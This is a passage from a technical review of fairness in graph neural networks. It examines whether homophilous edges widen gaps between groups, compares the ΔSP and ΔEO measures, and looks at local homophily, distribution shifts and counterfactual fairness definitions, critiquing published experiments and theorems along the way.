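Even the share of neighbours with the same label can't explain these differences, because it is 67% in three of the four cells, including the one with 92% accuracy and the one with 79%. People in (1,1) have more neighbours, which averages out more noise. Applied to labels, the separation formula predicts accuracies of about 94%, 86%, 86% and 88% for the four cells in order. It correctly ranks (0,0) first and (1,1) second, but the actual differences are much larger.

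Changing the edge probabilities could remove this gap without changing homophily. Suppose E1 to E4 all had a probability of 0.55%, and E9 and E10 both had 0.15%. The expected number of edges would be the same, and both sensitive and label homophily would stay at about 0.68. But the four cells would have identical neighbourhoods, so the edges would not lead a GCN to favour any of them.

Syn-2 combines unequal edges with a base-rate gap of 11.7 points. Group 0 has more positive members, and edges are most common inside the two larger cells, (0,1) and (1,0). For positive members of group 0, cell (0,1), 69% of a person's neighbours have the same label, and the GCN's accuracy was 88.5%, up from 73.2% for the MLP. For positive members of group 1, cell (1,1), only about 52% of neighbours have the same label, because many E8 edges lead to negative members of the same group. Accuracy for this cell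 fell slightly, from 65.6% with the MLP to 64.4% with the GCN, and ΔEO rose to 24 points.

*Grad2Fair* (2026) tests a way of reducing bias without knowing anyone's group. It varies the cell sizes in Syn-1 and keeps the other settings, which gives seven graphs whose base-rate gaps rise from 0 to 72 points in steps of 12. The paper ranks the graphs from least to most biased by the size of this gap. But a perfect classifier's ΔSP would also rise from 0 to 72 points, so a larger ΔSP is not evidence that the edges or the model added bias.

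The edges of Syn-1 also favour group 1, while the growing base-rate gap favours group 0. If accuracy in each cell stayed the same, the two effects would cancel at a base-rate gap of about 18 points. ΔSP would then be zero even though the model made very unequal errors.

### The rebuilt German, Bail and Credit graphs

Editing the similarity graphs had different effects on German and Credit. For German, Qian and colleagues removed 4,000 E7 edges and added 500 E1, 1,000 E3 and 1,000 E4 edges. For Credit, they removed E7 edges and added none. The paper reports 30,000 removals, but its edge counts imply 300,000.

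Sensitive homophily barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79 in German and from 0.96 to 0.95 in Credit. Yet the GCN's ΔSP fell from 36.7 to 24.5 on German, and its ΔEO fell from 28.8 to 6.2. On Credit, ΔSP rose from 11.5 to 16.9 and ΔEO rose from 9.6 to 24.3.

The edits affected different cells. The next table shows the percentage of neighbours with the same label, calculated from the published edge shares. Group 0 is the larger group in both datasets.

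| Cell | German, before → after | Credit, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 33 → 64 | 28 → 74 |
| (0,1) | 71 → 88 | 84 → 98 |
| (1,0) | 42 → 60 | 40, unchanged |
| (1,1) | 64 → 72 | 77, unchanged |

In German, every cell's neighbourhoods became more informative. In Credit, only those of the larger age group did, which fits the jump in ΔEO. But these percentages don't fully explain the changes in ΔEO, because the difference between the two positive cells in German grew from 7 to 16 points, which by itself should have widened ΔEO.

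In Bail, the edits replaced many edges between the races with edges within cells. Sensitive homophily rose from 0.52 to 0.65, and the GCN's ΔSP rose from 7.4 to 10.0. Bail is the only one of the three edited graphs in which homophily changed much, and its ΔSP moved in the direction the homophily claim predicts. But the GCN's accuracy also rose by almost 8 points.

All three edits added or removed edges based on the true labels, so the edited graphs contain information about those labels that no bank or court would have when building a graph. On Credit, the GCN's AUC rose from 67.6 to 91.5. Such graphs can show how a GCN responds to particular types of edge, but not how much a real similarity graph would help it.

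### Datasets selected for amplification

Qian and colleagues set two requirements for their new datasets. The edges had to improve predictions, and "graph structure should amplify the bias information". The second requirement makes sense for their purpose, which was to build a benchmark with bias for fairness methods to correct.

The same rule means the datasets can't be used to estimate how common amplification is. A collection limited to graphs in which edges widen ΔSP would show amplification every time, whether such graphs made up 5 out of every 20 or 19. The rise in ΔSP on all seven datasets is therefore no evidence about graphs in general, although the paper presents it as an experimental finding. The rule also didn't guarantee amplification on every measure, since ΔEO fell on Sport.

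Other new benchmarks have different selection criteria. Sasaki wanted larger graphs with more varied labels and sensitive attributes. Loveland and Koutra chose three graphs for their wide range of local label homophily. One of the three covers workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, where the task is to predict who gets banned and the sensitive attribute is language. The graphs in both collections were chosen for reasons other than the result in dispute, but they are not a random sample of the graphs that organisations use.

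### Choosing between ΔSP and ΔEO

Whether a wide ΔSP counts as bias depends partly on whether the labels are right. Yeom and Tschantz distinguish the recorded label from the fact it is supposed to measure. Courts, for example, want to know whether a defendant will reoffend, but their records show only who was caught. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and the police catch 40% of reoffenders in one group and 80% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 40%. A model that reproduces these records perfectly has a ΔEO of zero and a ΔSP of 20 points, entirely because of the difference in policing.

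ΔSP is the better measure in such a case, because ΔEO assumes the records are correct. ΔSP also needs no labels. Bargh and colleagues note that Dutch researchers used an equivalent measure to study checks on student grant recipients, where they lacked reliable labels for everyone. They advise caution with label-based measures when the labels are past human decisions, such as whom a company hired.

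The argument for ΔEO is that some recorded differences are real. Yeom and Tschantz use the example of predicting physical strength, where requiring equal rates of positive predictions for men and women could make a model too inaccurate to use. Whether someone repaid a loan is also a matter of fact, even if past discrimination affected their ability to repay. When the labels can be trusted, a large ΔSP may only reflect accurate predictions.

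But a small ΔEO doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because it ignores false positives. If half of each group is positive, the TPR is 80% in both, and the FPR is 10% in one group and 40% in the other, ΔEO is zero but ΔSP is 15 points. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can't amplify a disparity if the labels are correct and the model satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal FPRs across groups as well as equal TPRs.

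A third option is to compare the groups' overall error rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) argues for this over statistical parity when base rates differ, because a perfect model can still satisfy it. On Syn-1, though, this comparison would miss most of the problem. The GCN's accuracy there differed by only 3 points between the groups (about 89% and 86%), because each group had one cell that gained a lot from the edges and one that gained little.

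Yeom and Tschantz also propose a compromise test for partly biased labels. If a fraction α of the recorded base-rate gap is real, a model passes when its ΔSP is at most α times that gap. On the original Bail graph, the recorded gap between the races is 7.5 points. The GCN, with a ΔSP of 7.4, passes only if almost all of that gap is real, while the MLP, with a ΔSP of 0.8, passes even if only a ninth of it is. But if the labels are entirely correct, equal error rates would give both models a ΔSP of about 5 points, which is closer to the GCN's value than to the MLP's.

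## Which nodes and which models show the gap

A graph's sensitive homophily is an average over its edges, and people in the graph can have very different neighbourhoods. Pokec-n has a sensitive homophily of 0.96, but Loveland and colleagues found that about 1.5% of its users (roughly 1,000 people) have at least 40% of their friends in the other region. Label homophily varies much more from user to user.

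Such differences can change how a model treats similar people. Suppose members of group A have spent 6 years in their job on average and members of group B 4 years, and a model approves a loan for anyone whose average, taken over themselves and their friends, is at least 5. Two members of B have each worked for 4 years and have ten friends. The first has friends only in B, so the expected average is 4 and the model refuses the loan. The second has friends only in A, so the expected average is (4 + 60)/11, or about 5.8, and the model approves it.

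### Gaps within types of neighbourhood

To study such differences, Loveland and colleagues generated artificial graphs with 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges. They set label homophily and sensitive homophily each to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, which gives 25 combinations. Each new node attached to existing nodes with a probability proportional to the product of three numbers: one for whether the two nodes shared a label, one for whether they shared a group, and the existing node's number of ties. For example, with a sensitive homophily of 0.9 and a label homophily of 0.1, the first two numbers multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for an existing node with the same group and a different label, and to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for one with a different group and the same label.

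The researchers generated ten graphs and trained every model three times on each. They sorted nodes by local label homophily and local sensitive homophily, in steps of 0.2, and calculated ΔSP and ΔEO separately for each type of neighbourhood. In the main setting, all four combinations of group and label were equally common, so a perfect model would have had no gap.

Models that assume homophily were often unfair in neighbourhoods dominated by one group, whichever group that was. Models that tolerate heterophily did better in nearly all types of neighbourhood, most clearly where local sensitive homophily was at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. This fits the averaging formula, which predicts harm at both extremes.

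The advantage was also large where the two kinds of local homophily diverged. In these neighbourhoods, the models that assume homophily did worse by 18% on ΔSP and 35% on ΔEO. When most of a person's neighbours share their group but not their label, averaging over those neighbours adds a lot of information about the group and misleading information about the label.

Loveland and colleagues argue that in balanced graphs any unfairness must come from aggregation. That is plausible, but they did not check it by training a model on the features alone. In describing the features, they also mention only the group, not the label. If the label had no effect on the features, the models would have had very little to learn it from, and features are rarely that independent of the label in real data.

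Gaps within neighbourhoods also don't add up to the gap for the whole graph. Suppose a model accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B in one type of neighbourhood, and the reverse in another. If each group is split evenly between the two types, ΔSP is 20 points in each type but zero for the whole graph. Loveland and colleagues therefore warn that a better figure for the whole graph doesn't guarantee better treatment for everyone.

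### The same edges in different models

The models that assume homophily were a GCN, a GAT and SGC, a simplified GCN without non-linear functions. All three mix a person's own features with those of the neighbours in one weighted average. The other four (GraphSAGE, GCN-II, FA-GCN and H2GCN) keep the two apart to some degree. GraphSAGE, for instance, can give separate learned weights to the two parts:

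output = W₁ × own features + W₂ × average of neighbours' features

If the neighbours are misleading, training can make W₂ small or negative. In the ten-applicant loan example, plain averaging gives B2 a value of 4.6, below the cut-off of 5. With weights of 0.8 on B2's own 7 years and 0.2 on the neighbours' average of 4, the value would be 6.4. Those weights would also lead to the right decision for the other nine applicants, so both gaps would be zero without changing any edges.

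Loveland and colleagues compared the two families on Pokec-n and NBA. The table shows averages over the models in each family, in per cent or percentage points, with the reported spread.

| Dataset | Measure | Assume homophily | Tolerate heterophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 66 ± 2 | 69 ± 0 |
| | ΔSP | 6 ± 4 | 1 ± 1 |
| | ΔEO | 4 ± 2 | 2 ± 0 |
| NBA | Accuracy | 63 ± 5 | 72 ± 2 |
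| | ΔSP | 8 ± 5 | 4 ± 3 |
| | ΔEO | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 4 |

On Pokec-n, the heterophily-tolerant models had a smaller gap on both measures and were also more accurate, so they did not become fairer by giving everyone similar predictions. Their ΔSP of 1 point is lower than all three MLP results given earlier for Pokec-n, which ranged from 1.5 to 6.6 points. Those results come from other experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a GNN may be able to use highly homophilous edges without widening the gap at all.

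The NBA results conflict because ΔSP halved while ΔEO nearly doubled, rising 5 points. The test set has so few high-earning overseas players that one changed prediction moves ΔEO by more than that. Loveland and colleagues also consider the graph too small for firm conclusions.

Neither dataset can be used to test the claim about low sensitive homophily, because 98.5% of Pokec-n users and 93.7% of NBA players have a local sensitive homophily above 0.6. Label homophily does vary on Pokec-n. Among users with high sensitive homophily, the two families began to differ noticeably when fewer than 40% of a user's friends shared their label, as results on the artificial graphs had suggested.

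Models within one family can also differ. *FairGP* (2024), which proposes a fairness method for large graphs, reports a ΔSP on Pokec-n of 6.6 points for a GCN, 3.7 for a GAT and 2.2 for APPNP. APPNP first makes a prediction for each person and then averages the predictions along the edges. All three models were about equally accurate (66.5% to 67.5%). The order depends on the measure, since the GAT had a larger ΔEO than the GCN (7.5 points against 5.3). It also depends on the experiment, since Dai and Wang found almost the same ΔSP for a GCN and a GAT on this dataset.

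The edges and features are the same in each of these comparisons, so a graph's homophily cannot determine a model's bias by itself. It is less clear how much the model's design matters, since in Sasaki's benchmark it explained far less of the variation in ΔSP than the stopping rule did.

Another experiment by Loveland and colleagues suggests that some model designs amplify feature bias more than others. They used artificial graphs with high sensitive homophily and gradually weakened the link between features and group. With the link at a quarter of its full strength, most of the gaps for models that assume homophily had shrunk by at most a couple of per cent. The other models' gaps shrank by a similar amount, but were much smaller to begin with. Averaging over many same-group neighbours can recover a faint signal, which would explain why weakening the link had so little effect.

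A model that can handle heterophily isn't guaranteed to be fair either. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues study neural sheaf diffusion, which replaces the single weight on each edge with a learned matrix, so linked nodes don't have to become alike. The model can still preserve the difference between groups, so their simplest remedy adds a term to the averaging step that makes that difference fade faster. They describe when a graph's structure amplifies or reduces bias as an open problem.

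### Three datasets for local label homophily

In their later work, Loveland and Koutra use "homophily" to mean label homophily, so their results concern whether linked people share a label, not whether they share a group. They examine predictions for people whose local label homophily is rare in the training data. A GNN trained mostly on people whose friends share their label may learn to rely on friends when predicting a person's label, and then make mistakes about someone whose friends mostly have different labels.

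They built three datasets to study this question:

| Dataset | People | Edges | Average neighbours | Label | Sensitive attribute | Label homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 | 519,000 | 88 | Banned or not | Language | 0.58 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 | 59,845 | 17 | One of five majors | Gender | 0.39 |
| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 | 130,000 | 3.7 | One of five jobs | Gender | 0.38 |

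According to *GraphLand* (2024), a collection of graph benchmarks, two Toloka workers in Tolokers-Fair share an edge if they worked on the same task, so the edges are not friendships. FB-Penn94-Fair is a Facebook network of students. Pokec-Fair comes from the same social network as Pokec-z and Pokec-n, but has a different sample, label and sensitive attribute.

Loveland and Koutra call Tolokers-Fair homophilous and the other two datasets heterophilous, which is misleading because the datasets have different numbers of labels. With two labels, the chance level of homophily is at least 0.50, so 0.58 is at most slightly above it. With five equally common labels, the chance level would be 0.20, and 0.38 would be nearly twice that.

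They sorted people into bins by local label homophily and compared two ways of splitting them into training and test sets. In the ordinary split, both sets have the same mix of bins. The shifted split puts people from common bins into the training set and people from rare bins into the test set. A parameter γ controls the strength of the shift, with 0 for the ordinary split and 3 for the shifted one. For example, if three bins contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the people, γ = 3 puts about 99.5% of the first bin into training, 76% of the second and 0.4% of the third.

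The table shows how much ΔSP changed from the ordinary to the shifted split, in percentage points. For datasets with five labels, ΔSP is the largest gap found for any label. The second column gives the earth mover's distance, which measures how much homophily differs between the training and test sets. The plain models are a GCN, GraphSAGE and the heterophily-tolerant LINKX, and the fairness methods are two versions each of FairGNN and NIFTY. The averages for each group are calculated from the published results.

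| Dataset | Distance | Plain models | Fairness methods | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 0.037 | −4.7 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Tolokers-Fair | 0.082 | +3.3 | +12.5 | +8.6 |
| Pokec-Fair | 0.179 | +13.7 | +13.5 | +13.6 |

Loveland and Koutra see a near-linear relationship between the distance and the rise in unfairness, and repeat the claim in the version published in 2025. The claim rests on three points that do not lie close to a line. ΔSP rises five times as fast per unit of distance between the first two datasets as between the last two. The correlation is 0.90, but three pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a quarter of the time. The datasets also differ in their labels, sensitive attributes and number of ties, any of which could affect the result.

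### A baseline that also moves

A more serious problem with these figures is that they also depend on a feature-only model, whose ΔSP Loveland and Koutra subtracted from that of each GNN to remove the effect of the features. The people used to train and test the feature-only model changed in the same way as those for the GNNs, so its ΔSP could change too. A rise in the difference can mean that the GNN became less fair or that the feature-only model became fairer.

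On Tolokers-Fair, the second explanation seems more likely. NIFTY's accuracy was about 60 points lower than the feature-only model's, so it was wrong about most workers. It probably predicted the less common outcome for nearly everyone, which would make its ΔSP close to zero in both splits. Its ΔSP was 20 points below the feature-only model's in the ordinary split and about 7 points below in the shifted one. If NIFTY's ΔSP was close to zero in both, the feature-only model's fell from about 20 points to about 7.

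With those values added back, the GCN's own gap would have fallen from about 18 points to 14, GraphSAGE's from 15 to 4 and LINKX's from 22 to 8. None of the models would have become less fair in absolute terms, even though the average difference rose by 8.6 points.

Pokec-Fair has the largest rise, but the GCN's ΔSP was below the feature-only model's by 34 points in the ordinary split and 22 points in the shifted split. In the ordinary split, one version of NIFTY had a gap 76 points smaller than the feature-only model's. Since a gap can't be negative, the feature-only model's gap was at least 76 points and the GCN's was at least 42. Much of each gap may reflect real differences between men's and women's jobs, but the comparison still contradicts the idea that a GNN always has a wider gap than an MLP. Users' own features apparently separated men from women more sharply than the GCN's predictions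 did after it mixed in friends' features.

Loveland and Koutra also moved edges in each dataset to create one version with low label homophily (averaging about 0.23) and one with high (about 0.77), then repeated the comparison of splits. In the high-homophily versions, the test set consisted largely of people with unusually few same-label neighbours, and ΔSP rose by 8.8 points on average. In the low-homophily versions, where the test set had unusually many same-label neighbours, ΔSP fell by 5.4 points.

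This is better evidence that such people can fare worse, because ΔSP rose by 6 to 27 points for all three plain models on all three high-homophily graphs. The moving baseline is still a problem on Tolokers-Fair, where ΔSP rose by 7 to 11 points for all seven models. A fall in the feature-only model's gap alone could have caused that. But it cannot explain the whole pattern on the other two graphs, where ΔSP rose by more than 20 points for some models and fell for others.

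### What the theorem predicts

Loveland and Koutra support their experiments with a theorem about a GNN that adds a person's features to those of d neighbours and multiplies the sum by learned weights. One feature reflects the label, with an average strength of μₗ, and another reflects the group, with an average strength of μₛ. In training, everyone in group 0 has label 0 and everyone in group 1 has label 1, so the model can't separate the effect of the group from that of the label.

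The test compares two people who both have label 0 but belong to different groups. Both have a local homophily of h + α, where h is the homophily in training and α is the shift. The difference between their expected scores for the correct label is

μₛ²k(1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)) / [n(1 + d(2h − 1))(μₗ² + μₛ²)]

where k of the n training examples belong to group 0. The steps of the proof actually lead to twice this value, but the missing factor doesn't affect how the difference changes with α.

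Loveland and Koutra conclude that the difference increases with the size of the shift in either direction, and that it is nonzero when α is nonzero. The formula's results do not match this conclusion for a training homophily of 0.8 and ten neighbours. The last column shows the difference as a multiple of its value without a shift.

| Local homophily | Shift α | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
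| 1.00 | +0.20 | 1.57 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| 0.10 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 0.00 | −0.80 | −1.29 |

The groups' scores differ even without a shift, because the model has learned to use group membership. As local homophily falls below average, the difference shrinks, disappears at 0.45 and then changes sign, so the other group gets the higher score. This reversed difference is larger than the one without a shift only when local homophily is below 0.10. For people with above-average homophily, the difference grows, as the theorem's interpretation says.

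In the experiments with high-homophily graphs, ΔSP rose for heterophilous people, although hardly any of them would have had a local homophily low enough for the theorem to predict a larger difference. The theorem may describe a different situation. It assumes that a neighbour who shares a person's label also shares their group, so label and sensitive homophily are equal. It also concerns scores, and a difference in scores leads to different decisions only if it puts the two people on opposite sides of the cut-off.

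Unequal errors could explain the experimental result more simply. In the high-homophily versions, the plain models' accuracy fell by 4 to 35 points relative to the feature-only model's in the shifted split, so they may have made more errors. If any extra errors fell more heavily on one group or favoured different labels in the two groups, ΔSP could have risen without any change in how clearly the models represented the group. Errors were unequal in Qian and colleagues' Syn-2 graph, where the GCN was least accurate for a group of people with few same-label neighbours.

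### Testing on a different graph

A bank might train a GNN on customers in one region and use it in another, where people's ties follow group lines more or less closely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts*, studied this kind of change in sensitive homophily. They describe each person's neighbourhood by

uᵢ = |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of people in the neighbourhood, including the person, who belong to that person's group, and qᵢ is the share who don't. The value is 0 for an even mix and 1 if everyone belongs to the same group.

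The average of uᵢ over people can be high even when a graph's sensitive homophily looks balanced. Suppose everyone has ten neighbours, and half the people have ties only within their group while the other half have ties only to the other group. Sensitive homophily is then 0.50, which looks perfectly balanced when the groups are the same size, but the average of uᵢ is 0.91.

Li and colleagues derive a limit on unfairness that grows with u and with the difference between the groups' features. For ζ features, the squared distance between the averaged features of people from different groups is roughly

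ζ[σ₁² + σ₀² + u²(μ₁ − μ₀)²]

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means and σ₁² and σ₀² the variances. The formula correctly treats very high and very low homophily alike, but the proof leaves out the reduction in variance caused by averaging. The same expression holds before averaging with u = 1, so by this formula averaging could never increase the distance. The formula can rank graphs by risk, but it can't explain why a GNN would be more biased than an MLP.

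Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They divided Bail into communities, trained models on one, and tested them on thirty altered versions of each of two other communities, with u between 0 and 0.6. Since the training graph stayed the same, differences between a model's test results can't come from differences in what it learned. They measured unfairness by the equalized-odds gap, which is the average of the differences between the groups' true positive rates and true negative rates. Most models were fairest when neighbourhoods were evenly mixed, and became less fair as homophily rose or fell from that point.

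Accuracy, by contrast, rose steadily with homophily. Li and colleagues say this is because defendants of the same race tend to share a label, which makes same-race ties useful for prediction. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't easily explain the two-sided pattern in fairness. However, both test graphs come from Bail, so other networks might behave differently.

A shift in homophily between training and test graphs can also raise or lower accuracy. *GraphUniverse* (2025), which presents a generator of artificial graphs, shows this in a setting unrelated to fairness. Raising homophily in the test graphs could reduce performance for models trained at low homophily and improve it for models trained at medium homophily. The effect of a given set of edges therefore depends on what the model learned from its training graphs.

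Li and colleagues also tested models on nine unaltered graphs: four communities from Bail, four from Credit, and Pokec-n after training on Pokec-z. The GCN had a wider equalized-odds gap than the MLP on eight of the nine, but a wider ΔSP on only six. On Pokec-n, the GCN's ΔSP was 7.4 points and the MLP's was 4.9. The GCN's accuracy there was only 55%. GCNs trained and tested on Pokec-n reached 66.5% in *FairGP* and 70.5% in Dai and Wang's experiment. Yet the GCN's ΔSP was within the range of 3.5 to 9.6 points reported in earlier comparisons for GCNs trained on Pokec-n. Pokec-z and Pokec-n have almost the same sensitive homophily, so moving from one to the other changes the people and places much more than it changes how closely friendships follow region.

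## What it would mean for the edges to cause the bias

The claim that edges cause a GNN's bias can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others. Each meaning goes with its own question:

1. The rewiring question: if a researcher changed the edges, left all features and labels alone and retrained the model, would the gap between groups change?
2. The counterfactual question: if a person had belonged to the other group, and their ties and features had developed accordingly, would the model's prediction for them change?
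3. The origin question: did the social process that made the network homophilous also make the labels unequal?

Anyone with the data can answer the rewiring question by experiment. The counterfactual question also requires a theory of how group membership shapes people's lives. The origin question is about the network's history, which a single snapshot rarely records.

### A causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second. For a GNN that makes predictions about people, the main arrows are these:

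- Group affects features, edges and labels. Discrimination in hiring, for example, can shorten the time people spend in a job and make it harder for them to repay a loan.
- Features and labels affect edges, as when people with the same hobby meet or people with steady jobs befriend each other.
- Hidden traits, such as parents' wealth, affect features, edges and labels, but the data do not record them.
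- Features and edges feed the prediction. The training labels also influence it through the model's learned weights.

The role of the edges depends on which causal effects are strong. If group membership affects who people connect with, and those connections affect the prediction, the edges are a mediator, a step on the causal path from group to prediction. In a similarity graph, the edges are an effect of the features, so group membership can affect them only through the features, unless the linking rule used group directly. If a hidden trait leads people to befriend each other and also gives them the same label, the edges are correlated with the inequality in the labels but did not cause it.

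Researchers draw this diagram differently, and how they draw it can determine part of the answer in advance. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines a person's features and ties into one variable, so its diagram can't show which of the two carries the bias. In that diagram, group and label are independent until the model conditions on the features and ties, which depend on both.

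Suppose, for example, that a recorded score gives people one point for being reliable and one point for belonging to group 1, and that half of each group is reliable. A score of 1 could belong to a reliable member of group 0 or an unreliable member of group 1. A model that accepts everyone with at least one point accepts half of group 0 and all of group 1, a ΔSP of 50 points, although the groups are equally reliable. If the model also had each person's group as an input, it could accept only the reliable people, and there would be no gap.

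This mechanism is plausible, but the diagram leaves out data in which the true rates differ. In the Sport dataset, for example, race and sport are closely related before any model processes the graph.

### Two networks with the same homophily

Two invented networks show why we can't answer the rewiring question from sensitive homophily alone. Both have two groups of equal size, ten ties per person and a sensitive homophily of 0.8. Half of all people have a positive label. The only feature averages two points higher for people with a positive label than for people with a negative one, with a standard deviation of one point within each class.

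In the group network, edges depend only on group. The feature is unrelated to group, and half of each group is positive. In the trait network, edges depend on a hidden trait that sets the label, and 90% of group A have the trait but only 10% of group B. About 97% of edges join people who match on the trait. People there choose friends without regard to group, but because the trait is so unevenly distributed, 80% of edges still join people of the same group.

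A simple GNN averages each person's feature with those of their ten neighbours and puts its cut-off halfway between the two classes. Rewiring replaces all edges with random ones. The table gives approximate results, with accuracy in per cent and ΔSP in percentage points. The last network is the group network, except that the feature is half a point higher in one group.

| Network | Measure | Feature-only model | GNN, original edges | GNN, random edges |
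|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group network | Accuracy | 84 | 59 | 59 |
| | ΔSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trait network | Accuracy | 84 | over 99 | 59 |
| | ΔSP | 55 | 80 | 14 |
| Group network with feature bias | Accuracy | 83 | 58 | 58 |
| | ΔSP | 12 | 29 | 4 |

Rewiring changes nothing in the group network because there is no group difference for averaging to expose. In the trait network, it cuts ΔSP from 80 points to 14, but only by destroying the information that made the model accurate. The original 80 points are the base-rate gap, and ΔEO is zero before and after rewiring. A GNN that could learn to ignore misleading neighbours would rely on the feature instead and match the feature-only model, with a ΔSP of 55 points.

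So the edges cause the wider ΔSP in the trait network, in the sense of the rewiring question, even though nobody chose friends by group. Whether the wider ΔSP counts as bias depends on whether the labels are correct.

The group network with feature bias fits the usual complaint about GNNs much better. Its edges more than double the feature-only model's gap, and random edges nearly remove the gap without lowering accuracy. A fall in ΔSP after rewiring isn't enough to distinguish this case from the trait network, so studies also need to report accuracy and ΔEO.

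The trait network needs a very large base-rate gap to be highly homophilous. When half of all people have the trait and edges depend on nothing else, two equal groups can reach a homophily of 0.8 only if their shares of people with the trait differ by at least 77 points. Sport is a real example, with a base-rate gap of 85.5 points. If a network is just as homophilous but its labels barely differ between groups, its edges must follow either the group itself or traits that have little to do with the label.

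The counterfactual question and the rewiring question can have different answers in the same network. Suppose group membership does not cause the hidden trait in the trait network, and the two are correlated only because of who ended up in the data. Changing a person's group would then not change their trait, friends or feature, so the prediction would stay the same despite a ΔSP of 80 points. If group membership does cause the trait, for example through discrimination, the prediction could change, even though the data would look identical in both cases.

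### If a person's group had been different

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the counterfactual question into a formal requirement. A model satisfies graph counterfactual fairness if, for every person i,

P((Zᵢ)_S←s′ | X, A) = P((Zᵢ)_S←s″ | X, A)

Here Zᵢ is the model's representation of person i, and X and A are the observed features and edges. The lists s′ and s″ each assign a group to everyone in the network, and S←s′ denotes the hypothetical case in which people had belonged to the groups in s′. The equation must hold for every pair of lists, and with two possible groups, ten loan applicants have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists.

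Checking the requirement takes several steps:

1. Use the observed features and edges to estimate people's hidden traits.
2. Assign everyone a group from the list s′.
3. Work out what the features and edges would have been with those groups and traits.
4. Run the model on the altered graph, and compare its output with the output for another list.

Because each list covers everyone, the requirement also rules out any effect of the neighbours' groups. In the ten-applicant example, B2's average is 4.6 years, below the cut-off of 5. Suppose belonging to group B shortens people's time in their job by a year. If B1, B3 and B4 had belonged to group A, each would have one more year, and B2's average would be 5.2. The model would then approve B2's loan, even though B2's own group, feature and ties were the same.

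Ma and colleagues contrast this with an older test, which changes one person's recorded group and holds everything else fixed:

Φ(X with sᵢ = 0, A)ᵢ = Φ(X with sᵢ = 1, A)ᵢ

Φ is the part of the model that turns features and edges into representations. Any GNN that doesn't receive the sensitive attribute as an input passes this test automatically, however homophilous the graph and however wide the gap, because the test only checks whether the model uses that attribute directly. It can't detect whether group affects the prediction through people's friends.

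Letting the edges change with the person's group is closer to what people mean by discrimination, but it requires deciding which ties would have been different. Suppose B2 had belonged to group A, kept A4 and B3 as friends, and had two members of A in place of B1 and B4. If the new friends were A1 and A3, the average would be 5.8 and the model would approve the loan. If they were A5 and A6, it would be 3.6 and the model would refuse. The share of same-group friends is 75% either way, so the network's homophily doesn't determine whether the loan is approved.

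Notation can also blur the distinction. A survey by Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023), in *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, rewrites the definition as

P(hᵤ | do(S := s′), X, A) = P(hᵤ | do(S := s″), X, A)

where hᵤ is the representation of person u and "do" means setting a variable by intervention. Read literally, this compares representations for the same features and edges, so a model that uses only those inputs would always pass. The survey's explanation refers to "counterfactual graphs", which suggests that it intends the broader definition.

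#### Counterfactual fairness and ΔSP

Ma and colleagues propose GEAR, a method that trains a GNN to give each person similar representations in the original graph and in altered versions of it. To test it, they put 0%, 50% or 100% of people in group 1 and counted how many predictions changed. The table compares GEAR with an ordinary GCN.

| Dataset | Predictions changed (%), GCN → GEAR | ΔSP, GCN → GEAR |
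|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10.1 → 0.2 | 6.0 → 6.4 |
| Bail | 13.2 → 0.3 | 7.5 → 5.8 |
| Credit | 4.2 → 0.1 | 10.8 → 10.4 |

GEAR nearly eliminated the changes in predictions but hardly affected ΔSP on two of the three datasets. A model can therefore come close to passing a counterfactual test and still have about the same gap between groups. Conversely, FairGNN, Dai and Wang's fairness method, had a smaller ΔSP than the GCN on the synthetic data (4.2 points), but 68% of its predictions changed.

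The results for Bail and Credit depend on a crude causal model, because nobody knows the true one. To move a person to the other group, Ma and colleagues add the average difference between the groups to that person's features. This treats the whole difference as an effect of group membership, even if hidden traits or selection produced part of it. They then redraw the edges with a rule that makes links more likely between people who have similar features or belong to the same group. They also tried other causal models and report generally consistent results.

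The true causal model is known for the synthetic data, and it shows how graph counterfactual fairness can conflict with accuracy. A hidden trait influences the features, edges and labels, and the share of a person's neighbours who belong to group 1 also directly affects the label. A perfect classifier would have to use that share and would therefore violate the fairness requirement.

#### What to hold fixed

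Other researchers make the problem manageable by restricting what can change. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, compare only two situations, one in which everyone belongs to the favoured group and one in which everyone belongs to the other. They call a classifier causally fair if its average prediction is the same in both. They keep the network fixed, so their measure includes the effect of neighbours' groups on a person's features but not the effect of group on friendships. In both situations every edge joins two people of the same group, so homophily cannot vary.

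Even with fixed edges, a graph is harder to model than an ordinary table. Someone with two friends and someone with twenty combine their friends' influence differently, so the same rule does not govern both people's features. Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each feature arises in two steps. One shared rule summarises the groups in a person's neighbourhood, given its structure, and a second shared rule turns that summary into the feature.

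Wang, Du and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (March 2026). They generate artificial graphs with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. They ask whether an edge would exist if the people at its ends had different sensitive attributes, and they let the edges change while holding all other features fixed. They also assume that those features are independent of group. If this is false, for example because group affects years in the job, the features can carry group differences into the supposedly fair edges.

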